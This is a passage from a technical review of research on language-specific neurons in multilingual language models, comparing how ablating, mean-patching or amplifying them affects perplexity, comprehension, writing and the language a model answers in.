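Results for Hindi vary just as widely. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to Hindi in its own script but not in Latin letters. Replacing their activations with average values multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.74, an increase of about 2.0 nats. Zeng and colleagues multiplied Hindi perplexity by 272 in LLaMA-2 7B, an increase of 5.6 nats, but they switched off 11.5 percent of the model's neurons.

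Switching off the neurons chosen by LAPE harms the target language relatively little. Armstrong and colleagues note that the perplexity increases in Tang and colleagues' paper are below one unit, and *CRANE* (2026) reports little effect on multiple-choice tests. Much of this may be because LAPE selects so few neurons. In LLaMA-2 7B, it assigns about 1,000 neurons to French, or 0.3 percent of the total, while Armstrong and colleagues switch off 2 percent for each language.

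### How damage grows with the number of neurons

Armstrong and colleagues repeated their experiment, switching off six different shares of the network, from 0.5 to 20 percent. The results for Chinese in Mistral illustrate the general pattern. The last row is calculated from their statement that switching off 2 percent does 91.6 percent of the damage that switching off 20 percent does.

| Share of neurons off | Number of neurons | Added NLL (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by |
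|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,293 | 6.09 | 440 |
| 2% | about 9,200 | 8.58 | 5,300 |
| 5% | about 22,900 | 9.03 | 8,300 |
| 20% | about 91,800 | about 9.4 | about 12,000 |

Switching off the first 2,293 neurons causes about two thirds of the damage. Switching off ten times as many adds only about 3 nats. In all three models, the damage for every kind of text grows quickly up to the 2 percent dose and levels off by 5 percent. The models differ a great deal at the 0.5 percent dose, where Qwen's NLL on Chinese rises by only 0.57 nats.

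Armstrong and colleagues give two figures for the share of the maximum damage that the 2 percent dose causes. They report about 94 percent across all the models and kinds of text in their introduction, but an average of 72 percent in their results section. The lower figure fits their other results better. Chinese in Mistral reaches 92 percent, and they describe the curves for Chinese and Spanish as steeper than those for English and code, so an average that includes the flatter curves should be below 92 percent.

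The levelling-off comes partly from subtracting the random control, which does more damage as more neurons are switched off. Zeng and colleagues found that switching off a random 17 percent of LLaMA-2 7B's neurons raised perplexity by 31 to 62 percent (0.27 to 0.48 nats), depending on the language. Subtracting this much hardly matters for Chinese in Mistral, where the total damage is above 9 nats, but it could noticeably flatten the curve for a language with only 1 or 2 nats of damage.

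Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on French in LLaMA-2 70B. They raised the share of neurons they treated as language-specific from 0 to 10 percent and switched off the French ones at each step. Perplexity on French rose considerably, and Spanish was the only other language with a large increase.

### What the broken output looks like

Tang and colleagues print an excerpt from one answer that LLaMA-2 70B gave with its Chinese neurons switched off. They had asked it in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, to play a climber on the summit of Everest. The model began in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, then repeated the sentence in English and went back to Traditional Chinese. It also replaced two characters in the mountain's Chinese name with the Latin letters "my" and "ma".

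Tang and colleagues call this a severe degradation, which is accurate if the output is judged as Simplified Chinese. But apart from the change of script, the first sentence matches the intact model's character for character, and the rest of the excerpt stays on topic and describes much the same feelings.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* describes a similar mixing of scripts inside single words. It appeared when the researchers disabled neurons that respond to a language even if its words are scrambled, though the text was otherwise still fluent. Disabling random neurons did not cause the mixing.

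Zeng and colleagues gave BLOOM 7B and LLaMA-2 7B short passages from the Book of Genesis to continue. They report that both models produced malformed characters when the Chinese neurons were switched off. Computers store most Chinese characters as three bytes, and both models can build a character one byte at a time. If a model gets one of the bytes wrong, it outputs a symbol that no screen can display. One BLOOM continuation was blank, and one from LLaMA-2 was a long row of the digit 1.

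French broke down differently. With its French neurons off, BLOOM drifted into Spanish, sometimes within a sentence. One sentence begins "La Bible nous enseigne" and ends "fue obra de Dios". LLaMA-2 wrote two grammatical French sentences about the Earth and the Moon but called the Moon "La Luna". Given another French prompt, it kept repeating the English title of a short story.

These samples are only suggestive, because there are three prompts per language and the intact models also did badly on some of them. With all its neurons on, LLaMA-2 continued one French verse with a list of invented footnotes and one Chinese verse with the same two characters repeated. The collapse was also less uniform than Zeng and colleagues suggest. With its Chinese neurons off, BLOOM still continued one of the three Chinese prompts in readable Chinese, about God resting on the seventh day. It switched from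 the prompt's Traditional characters to Simplified ones, the reverse of the switch in the Everest example.

The type of neuron also affects how the output breaks. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes inward neurons, which carry text from its own language into the model's shared representation, from outward neurons, which carry the result back out. Llama 3 8B wrote gibberish with 1,000 inward neurons switched off. Switching off 1,000 outward neurons instead often had the same effect, but the model sometimes gave a coherent and relevant answer in another language, such as English.

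### Why English is the hardest to remove

In the same experiments, switching off the English neurons hardly harmed the models' English. BLOOM still continued Genesis in fluent biblical English, and LLaMA-2 wrote correct English sentences, though it repeated them. When Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 70 questions in English with its English neurons off, it switched to Spanish, French or Russian in only a few cases.

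Zeng and colleagues also measured the effect on perplexity. They scored each neuron by how much it helps make the model's activity similar across texts in the same language. They assigned a neuron to a language if its score for that language was more than two standard deviations above its average score over nine languages. The table shows the share of neurons they switched off for six of the nine languages and the resulting rise in perplexity on each.

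| Language | BLOOM 7B: neurons off | BLOOM 7B: perplexity rise | LLaMA-2 7B: neurons off | LLaMA-2 7B: perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 22% | 4.8% | 10% |
| French | 2.9% | 20% | 3.2% | 46% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 17% | 5.8% | 67% |
| Chinese | 6.3% | 47% | 6.6% | 145% |
| Hindi | 4.5% | 220% | 11.5% | 27,093% |
| Indonesian | 3.1% | 1,498% | 14.4% | 517% |

In LLaMA-2, switching off a language's neurons raises perplexity least for English, out of nine languages. Switching off random neurons as a control raised English perplexity by 31 percent, three times as much as switching off the English neurons did, but the control also removed more than three times as many neurons. In BLOOM, English is no harder to damage than French or Spanish. English makes up about 90 percent of LLaMA-2's training text and only a third of BLOOM's, so how little English is damaged seems to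 depend on its share of the training text.

LAPE identifies only 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which may partly explain why switching them off does little harm. But English also holds up better when every language loses the same number of neurons. Armstrong and colleagues switched off 2 percent of neurons for each kind of text, and in all three of their models the damage grew most slowly for English.

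An experiment with Basque also counts against the idea that the number of neurons alone explains how far a language collapses. Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?*, applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B and to a version further trained on Basque text. In the original model, switching off the Basque neurons hurt Basque more than any other language. In the further-trained version, Basque was no longer the most affected language, although it still had more neurons than English, French or Spanish. Switching off the English neurons did not hurt English the most in either model.

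Sarasua and Saralegi suggest that when a model is trained mainly on one language, its knowledge of that language spreads over so many neurons that no small set is essential. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but it fits the difference between LLaMA-2 and BLOOM.

How researchers define an active neuron also affects how far the language collapses. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the whole range of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values, and selects neurons whose range for one language barely overlaps with their ranges for the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the English neurons chosen by LAPE or by a later refinement of it did not measurably damage the model's English. Switching off those chosen by the new method raised English NLL by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia text and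 1.87 nats on FLORES+.

Some neurons are therefore specific to English, and LAPE misses many of them because it treats negative values as "off". Even so, a rise of 1.87 nats multiplies perplexity by about 6.5, and the model still predicts English far better than chance. Much of its remaining ability probably depends on neurons it also uses for other languages, which a method that looks for English-specific neurons will not find.

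## Does the model lose the language, or only stop writing in it?

Switching off a model's French neurons could damage three abilities: understanding French, writing French, and choosing French as the language of an answer. Many of the scores in the previous section, such as those for summaries, don't show which of these were damaged.

The difference matters if the aim is to remove the language. A model that understands French but no longer writes it can still follow instructions in French and use facts from French documents.

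Most of the evidence suggests that the model mainly becomes worse at writing in the language and less likely to respond in it. In some experiments it also understands the language less well, but this effect is smaller and occurs mainly when the disabled neurons are in the early layers.

### Reading comprehension and the early layers

Zhao and colleagues divided the 32 layers each of Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B into an early, a middle and a late block. The early block is the first eight layers in Vicuna and the first six in Mistral, and the late block is the last two in Vicuna and the last three in Mistral. They switched off the neurons that PLND had assigned to German, Chinese or Spanish in one block at a time, then tested the models on XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

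The table shows accuracy in percent. The "other" columns average German, Chinese and Spanish, each tested with its own neurons off. The English columns show accuracy in English with those same neurons off.

| Block switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other | Mistral, English | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Early | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Middle | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
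| Late | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

Switching off the early neurons lowered scores by 7 to 8 points in the other languages and by about 1 point in English. The early layers therefore seem to contain neurons that help the model read particular languages. But the loss is partial, since both models kept more than 85 percent of their original score.

Zhao and colleagues set the boundaries between blocks using Chinese scores on this same test, so the loss measured for Chinese is probably too high. In Vicuna, switching off the neurons in the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by only 0.4 points, while extending the block to eight layers lowered it by 10.6. The average loss for German and Spanish is about 6.4 points in both models, so the effect does not depend on Chinese alone.

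Switching off the late neurons alone lowered the summarisation test score by only 1 to 1.5 points, so they matter surprisingly little for writing. Either the neurons responsible for the collapse on that test are in the early or middle blocks, or the model can still summarise when any one block's neurons are switched off, but not when all three blocks' neurons are.

Zhao and colleagues did not test summarisation with only the early or only the middle neurons switched off, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The early neurons alone are an unlikely cause, because the models could still answer most of the reading questions without them. The middle neurons are a more likely cause, but switching them off in Vicuna hurt reading in English as much as in the other languages, which fits the earlier suspicion that some of the collapse is general damage.

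### Comparing a test that needs writing with one that doesn't

XQuAD is an imperfect test of understanding because the model has to write a few words in the language to answer. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) also used XNLI, which requires no writing. The model reads two sentences, and an extra output layer labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33 percent accuracy.

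They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of each task and tested them in other languages. The table shows results before and after setting the neurons chosen by LAPE to zero, for the two languages that appear in both tests. An XQuAD answer counts as correct here only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

| Model and language | XNLI, intact | XNLI, neurons off | XQuAD, intact | XQuAD, neurons off |
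|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.8% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0% | 74.4% | 38% | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.2% | 39% | 13% |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1% | 74.9% | 38% | 22% |

Accuracy on the sentence pairs hardly changed, but the models gave between a fifth and two thirds fewer exact answers. Zeroing neurons chosen by a second method changed the XQuAD scores by at most 5 points, which serves as a rough control.

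Setting the neurons to zero had little effect on XNLI, but it clearly raised perplexity and damaged the written answers. Mondal and colleagues take the small effect on XNLI as a sign that zero is a poor way to deactivate a neuron. A simpler explanation is that these neurons matter much more for writing Vietnamese and Hindi than for understanding them.

The two tests also differ in difficulty. XQuAD requires the model to find a detail in a whole paragraph, so some of the loss could be a loss of understanding. A related result for Chinese suggests that much of the loss has another cause. When Mondal and colleagues held Mistral Nemo's Chinese neurons at a high value, the share of exact answers fell from 47 percent to 0. A more lenient score, which credits partial overlap with the reference answer, fell only from 74.9 to 61.6. The model evidently still found the right part of the passage in most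 cases but did not copy the answer exactly.

The position of the neurons could explain why reading survives. LAPE finds few language-specific neurons in the early layers of these two models, and Zhao and colleagues found the clearest effect on reading in the early layers.

### Neurons that carry text in and out

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* explains in more detail how reading a language could be separate from writing it. It proposes inward and outward neurons, with a shared representation between them that is close to English.

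To find these neurons, the researchers ran translated sentence pairs through each model and averaged the internal vectors at every layer. They computed one average for the language, such as Japanese, and one for the shared representation, which they estimated from the English and Japanese vectors together. They then scored each neuron by how much its output alone turned the running vector towards one of these averages. For example, a neuron that raises the cosine similarity to the shared average from 0.50 to 0.53 scores 0.03 on that sentence.

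The inward neurons are the 1,000 in layers 1 to 20 that move text most strongly towards the shared average. The outward neurons are the 1,000 in layers 21 to 32 that move it most strongly towards the language's own average. Each set is about 0.2 percent of the model's neurons. The researchers switched off each set in turn and gave three models open-ended writing tasks in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

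| Model | Inward neurons off | Outward neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Gibberish in every language | Often gibberish, but some relevant answers in another language |
| Mistral 7B | Less fluent, with loops in Italian and shortened answers in Dutch | Less fluent, with occasional coherent answers in another language |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Mostly coherent, with less varied sentences | Much repetition, and some relevant answers in another language or a mixture of two |

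The answers in another language are the most informative. With the outward neurons off, Llama responded to a Japanese request for an email apologising to a manager for a missed deadline by writing a suitable email in English. Asked in Japanese about the causes of climate change, Aya answered in Chinese and gave much the same causes as before. Its answer to a Korean question about overpopulation was in Korean mixed with Japanese words.

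In one case, Mistral even gave a better answer with its outward neurons off. An Italian prompt asked it to write a complaint to a seller about damaged goods. The intact model replied in Italian as if it were the seller's support team. With the neurons off, it wrote the complaint correctly, but in English.

These examples show that a model can still understand a question after it stops answering in the question's language. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers did not count the language switches. They read 50 answers per language in each condition, using machine translation for the languages they did not know well.

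Llama's gibberish is weaker evidence that inward neurons are needed for understanding. With these neurons off, Llama's average internal vector at layer 20 had almost no similarity to the original (cosine between −0.15 and 0.06), while in Mistral and Aya the cosine stayed between 0.83 and 0.95. Switching off another language's inward neurons disrupted Llama about as badly, which suggests that the inward neurons include a few that Llama needs for all text.

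With its inward neurons off, Llama also scored exactly zero on MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice exam. Most of the questions have ten options, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 10 percent. A score of zero means Llama was not producing usable answers, so the exam could not measure its understanding.

Inward neurons are mostly not specific to one language. In Llama, Dutch and Italian share about 860 of their 1,000 inward neurons and about 680 of their outward ones. Japanese and Dutch share about 560 inward neurons but only about 370 outward ones. A method that looks for neurons tied to a single language will therefore tend to find outward neurons and miss many of the inward ones. Switching off the neurons it finds should hurt writing more than reading, as it did in Mondal and colleagues' experiments.

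### Changing the language of the answer

If certain neurons influence whether a model answers in a particular language, raising their activations should make it switch to that language. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages. They suppressed the neurons of the question's language by setting their activations to zero or to a small negative value. At the same time, they raised the activation of each of a second language's neurons by that neuron's average activation on text in the second language.

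Suppressing the first language and boosting the second, using 5 percent of the model's neurons, produced answers in the intended language 55.4 percent of the time. Boosting the second language alone did so 43.3 percent of the time. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and German were among the easier languages to make the model use, while results were inconsistent for languages that are probably rarer in the training text.

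A program identified the language of each answer but did not check its content, so the success rate measures only which language the model used, not the quality of its answers. The printed examples make sense. When asked in Russian where it was from, the model answered in German that it came from Germany, and when asked in French for its name, it gave a Korean name in Korean. The model had to understand some of the question to answer this way, but it may have needed to recognise only one or two words of a stock phrase.

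The same researchers extended their test with 70 English questions by switching off more languages' neurons in turn. With the English and French neurons off, the answers shifted mainly to Russian. When they also switched off Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, answers appeared in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Adding German, Russian and Arabic shifted the answers to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted throughout. The model seems to fall back on other languages in a certain order, so suppressing one leads it to answer more in the next.

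*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate above 90 percent, but defines success much more loosely. The researchers gave three small models incomplete sentences, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compared the probability of the correct answer in two languages. They counted an intervention as successful if it made the answer in the target language even slightly more probable relative to the answer in the original language.

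Suppose a model gives the English answer a probability of 0.6 and the Chinese answer 0.0001, and amplifying the Chinese neurons changes these to 0.5 and 0.0005. The intervention counts as a success, even though the English answer is still a thousand times more likely. A change equally likely to favor either language would succeed about half the time, so the baseline for the 90 percent is roughly 50 percent.

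One of their results also shows a problem with switching neurons off by setting them to zero. When they held the English neurons of Gemma 2 2B at zero, the model shifted from Indonesian towards English on every prompt. They were setting the gate's output, which is often slightly negative when a neuron is off, so setting it to zero may have raised it slightly. When they instead held the neurons at a low value typical of English text, the model shifted towards English on 9.7 percent of prompts.

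### Choice of language and ability in it

Rahmanisa and colleagues ran a translation experiment that more clearly separates a model's choice of language from its ability to use that language. They gave the models English sentences to translate and either named the language or asked only for a translation "into the target language". They then amplified the neurons for the intended language.

The table shows selected results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Each cell gives the score before and after amplification.

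| Model and language | Language named | Language not named |
|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 7B, French | 30.5 → 29.1 | 0.3 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 21.3 → 23.4 | 1.1 → 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Portuguese | 44.8 → 43.0 | 0.4 → 12.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 12.2 → 14.9 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| SeaLLMs 7B, Quechua | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.6 → 0.7 |

Amplifying the neurons for French worked almost as well as naming French in the prompt. When the prompt already named French, amplification made the translation slightly worse, so it changed which language the model wrote but did not improve its French. It didn't help with Quechua either, which the model could hardly write to begin with. Swahili is a partial exception, because amplification improved the translations when the prompt named Swahili, but it could not replace the instruction.

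Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) base their method, Neural FOXP2, on the same distinction. When a prompt does not specify a language, they compare the total probability of English tokens with that of Hindi or Spanish tokens over the first three steps of the answer. English has the higher total by default, which they interpret as a preference rather than a limit on what the model can do.

Neural FOXP2 pushes the model towards Hindi or Spanish and away from English. It acts on features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of many simpler patterns. Its "language neurons" are therefore not neurons in the sense used here. Saha and colleagues report better Hindi and Spanish results in Llama 3 8B on translation, question answering, inference and summarisation. If the unmodified model sometimes answered in English, part of that gain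 could come from answering in the right language more often.

Mondal and colleagues found no such benefit. They set the neurons for Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu to values typical of text in those languages, hoping to raise accuracy on XNLI. The best gains were below 1 point, and some scores fell by several points. The effects on XQuAD were erratic. When they set Llama's Chinese neurons to their average values, the share of exact answers fell from 56 to 10 percent with one method of choosing the neurons and rose to 61 percent with another.

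Training the neurons did not help either. Mondal and colleagues used English task examples to update only the English neurons, only the target language's neurons, or both, and XNLI accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. Zhao and colleagues did get gains of about 2 to 3 points in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili, but they trained each language's neurons on 400 documents in that language. Those gains may come from the new text, since the neurons alone don't supply knowledge of a language the model has barely learned.

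Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also take part in solving the task, so overwriting them destroys useful information. Gurgurov and colleagues blame the overwriting itself. They report gains on the same two tests when they add to the activations instead, using models that were not trained on the task.

The difference between choosing a language and being able to use it could explain some of this disagreement. On XNLI, a model with a three-label output layer produces a label instead of text, so better control over its output language can't raise its score. A model that has to write its answer, with no training on the task, can fail in more ways, including by using the wrong language.

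### How to tell the three losses apart

If a model with its French neurons off answers a French question correctly in Spanish, that is evidence that it still understands some French, but the strength of the evidence depends on the question. A model that knows only Spanish could easily answer "Quelle est la capitale de l'Irlande ?", because the important words look almost the same in both languages. A correct answer is better evidence when it depends on understanding French grammar, or when the two languages are unrelated, such as Japanese and English.

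A correct answer in Spanish also doesn't show that the model can no longer write French, since the deactivation may only have made Spanish more likely. The experimenter can check by asking the question again, telling the model to answer in French, and supplying the first few French words of the answer. If good French follows, the deactivation changed only which language the model answers in by default.

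Three tests together would separate most cases. The table gives the expected result if the model has lost only one of the three abilities.

| Test | Understanding lost | Writing lost | Choice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| French passage, multiple-choice answer | Near guessing | Normal | Normal |
| English text to translate, with French named and the first words given | Weaker as the text gets longer | Broken French | Normal |
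| Open French question, graded in any language | Wrong content | Right content, broken French | Right content, another language |

In the first test, the experimenter should compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters instead of reading its reply. Otherwise a model that produces gibberish will score zero however much it understands, as Llama did on MMLU-ProX.

The second test can't completely separate writing from understanding, because a language model reads its own earlier words as it writes. A model that can no longer understand French will also lose track of its own French sentences. Asking for the French translation of a single English word avoids most of this problem.

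Negative log-likelihood can also separate choice from the other two losses. The probability of a French token is the total probability of all French tokens multiplied by the token's share of that total. The surprise therefore splits into two parts:

−ln p(token) = −ln P(French) − ln p(token, given French)

Suppose an intact model gives French tokens a total probability of 0.95, and the correct token has 40 percent of that. The correct token's surprise is 0.97 nats. After deactivation, the total falls to 0.01, but the correct token keeps its 40 percent share. Its surprise rises by 4.55 nats to 5.52. The whole increase comes from the first term, the choice of language, because the model still ranks French words exactly as well as before.

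This split works best for languages with their own script, because languages that share one, such as French and Spanish, have many tokens in common. Chinese would be a good candidate, because Armstrong and colleagues measured a large rise in Mistral, and the split could show how much of it comes from each term.

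## Do the chosen neurons carry the language or only respond to it?

A neuron can respond strongly to French even if the model can process French without it. Scores such as LAPE measure only the response. Researchers have to switch the neurons off to find out whether the model depends on them. When they do, the neurons LAPE selects look important in some experiments and hardly matter in others.

The same dispute arose earlier over image classifiers. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) recounts that networks whose units responded more selectively to one class of image generalised no better than others, and sometimes worse. A later group got the same result when it removed units one at a time, but selectivity appeared to help when the group removed many together. Redundancy could explain the difference, since a network can often function without one unit if others do similar work.

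*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* found that, in Llama 3.2 1B, LAPE selects both neurons that carry Hindi and neurons that only respond to it. The researchers applied LAPE to ordinary Hindi text and again to the same text with the words of each sentence shuffled. Zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected both times multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. Zeroing those it selected only on the ordinary text multiplied perplexity by 1.08.

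### Tracing an output back to the neurons

Yifan Le and Yunliang Li made this objection to LAPE in January 2026, in *CRANE*, and proposed a method that scores each neuron by its contribution to the model's output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score for an output and works backwards. Suppose the score is 6 and three neurons contributed 4, 3 and −1 to it, which are their relevances. The procedure then divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the relevances still add up to 6 at every earlier layer.

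Arora and colleagues use a closely related score that is easier to write down:

relevance of a neuron = its activation × change in the output score per unit of activation

They compute the second factor, the output's sensitivity to the neuron's activation, in a simplified copy of the model with its nonlinear steps held fixed. A neuron with an activation of 5 has no relevance if the output doesn't depend on it, while one with an activation of 0.5 has a relevance of 2 if each unit of activation adds 4 to the score. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise explains that a neuron ranks high on a similar score only if it responds to the input and the output is sensitive to its response.

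Le and Li compute relevances for many texts in each language, counting each column of the feed-forward weight matrices as a neuron. They don't simply keep the neurons with the highest average relevance. They use kurtosis, which measures how far a set of values is dominated by a few extreme ones:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on one text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R over all the texts. The method selects neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language and low for the others.

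Kurtosis is an odd way to look for neurons that a language needs, because it favours neurons that matter a great deal on a few texts over those that matter steadily on most of them. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 on half of the French texts and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. If it has a relevance of 1 on only one text in a hundred, its kurtosis is about 98. Multiplying all the relevances by a thousand doesn't change the kurtosis. Le and Li acknowledge that other statistics might work better, and they use kurtosis only to pick candidates, which they then test by setting them to zero.

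### CRANE's results

They ran that test on LLaMA-2 7B with three multiple-choice exams: MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each random set has as many neurons as the set chosen for the language named.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
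| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

Switching off LAPE's neurons changed no score by more than 1.2 points, and in all nine cells it did less harm than switching off random neurons. Switching off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons cut accuracy in Vietnamese by 14.9 points.

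LangSpec-F1, the last column, combines two fractions. Precision compares the drop in the target language with the largest drop in any other language, and recall compares it with the target language's original score:

precision = target drop / (target drop + largest other drop)

recall = target drop / original target score

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Switching off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowers the Vietnamese score by 0.1489 and the English score, the next most affected, by 0.1062. Precision is the Vietnamese drop divided by the sum of the two drops, 0.1489 / 0.2551, or 0.584. Recall is the Vietnamese drop divided by the original Vietnamese score, 0.1489 / 0.3722, or 0.400. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.475, which matches the published score.

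The score of 0.475 suggests a moderately clean removal, but it understates the damage to other languages because the formula ignores guessing. Guessing would earn about 25 percent on all three exams. Measured from that baseline, switching off the Vietnamese neurons removed all of the model's ability in Vietnamese, two thirds of it in Chinese and half of it in English, where accuracy fell from 45.8 to 35.2 percent.

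The "English" neurons did even worse by this measure. Switching them off removed 53 percent of the model's above-chance score in English, 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese. They look more like neurons the model needs for every language than like neurons specific to English.

The Chinese neurons failed the test. Switching them off lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, less than it lowered accuracy in English or Vietnamese, and about half as much as the random control did. Their score is therefore 0.08, below the control's 0.15.

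Le and Li also had GPT-4o rate the model's written answers from 1 to 10, and here the pattern reversed. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese rating from 2.37 to 1.47, while switching off a random set lowered it only to 2.16. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese rating only from 1.93 to 1.71, but lowered the English rating from 3.23 to 2.13. On this test a random set also reached a LangSpec-F1 of 0.44 for English, because the formula doesn't subtract the damage from switching off random neurons.

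CRANE's best evidence comes from LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a version of the model trained to hold conversations. Le and Li switched off the same Vietnamese neurons in this version, without selecting them again. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 40.7 to 28.7 percent, a loss of about three quarters of its above-chance score. English lost 13 percent of its above-chance score and Chinese lost 22 percent. At least some of the neurons therefore matter more for Vietnamese than for the other two languages, but a result for one language in one model family is limited evidence that the method works generally.

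### Comparing whole distributions

CRANE replaces activity with relevance. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, keeps activity as the criterion but uses more information about it. It compares a neuron's full range of activations in each pair of languages, using the overlap coefficient:

overlap of languages k and m = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv

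Here pₖ(v) is the density of activation value v on text in language k. The result is the area under both curves, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

A hypothetical neuron fires on every token in every language. Its activation is spread evenly between 2.5 and 4.5 on Japanese and between 1 and 3 on the other languages. The two distributions overlap only from 2.5 to 3, where each has a density of 0.5, so their overlap is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. LAPE would reject this neuron, although an observer who saw only its activation could usually tell whether the text was Japanese.

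With seven languages, there are 21 such overlaps per neuron. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If this largest overlap is below a cut-off, about 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B, the method keeps the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group, which in the example contains only Japanese. The researchers also tried several other measures of how two curves differ. Measures with a fixed maximum, like the overlap, selected nearly the same neurons. Measures that grow with the size of the activations selected many more neurons and were much less selective.

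The next table compares the single-language neurons that this method and LAPE find in Llama 3.1 8B. It shows the added NLL, in nats, on Wikipedia text in the target language after zeroing the neurons and after mean-patching them.

| Language | LAPE: neurons | LAPE: zeroed | LAPE: mean-patched | Distribution-aware: neurons | Distribution-aware: zeroed | Distribution-aware: mean-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
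| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Average | 655 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 425 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

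The Chinese figures are tiny because the method files most Chinese neurons under a group shared with Japanese.

The paper's main result, that its method does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as LAPE, comes from the mean-patched columns. On FLORES+ sentences the ratio is 5.4. The same calculation on the zeroed columns gives only 2.4. With zeroing, LAPE does slightly more total damage, 0.41 nats against 0.37, though it uses about 50% more neurons. The new method still finds more effective neurons on average, but about half of its reported advantage depends on how the researchers switched the neurons off.

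The paper also groups the neurons by which method selected them. Mean-patching the 3,598 that only LAPE chose added 0.10 nats on average. The 989 that both methods chose added 0.27 nats, and the 1,983 that only the new method chose added 0.30. So most of LAPE's neurons in this model respond to a language but have little effect on how well the model handles it.

Those figures also show some redundancy. Switching off the new method's two groups separately adds 0.27 and 0.30 nats, but switching off both adds 1.20, more than twice the sum, as one would expect if each group partly makes up for the loss of the other. Whether a model needs a neuron can therefore depend on which other neurons are already off. This is also a problem for relevance scores, which come from an intact model, where a backup neuron may contribute little.

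### What mean-patching does to the English neurons

In the table, the gap between zeroing and mean-patching is largest for English. Zeroing the 188 English neurons has no measurable effect, but mean-patching them more than quadruples perplexity. The neurons' activations average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages, and about 70 percent of the neurons average below zero on English. Zeroing them therefore barely changes their activations on English text, while mean-patching raises them to a level they normally reach only on text in other languages.

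The researchers conclude that the neurons encode English partly through negative values, which zeroing doesn't disrupt. But many of these neurons are quiet on English and active on everything else, so they could equally be called detectors of non-English text. Under this interpretation, mean-patching harms English by adding a false signal, and the model may not lose anything it uses to write English.

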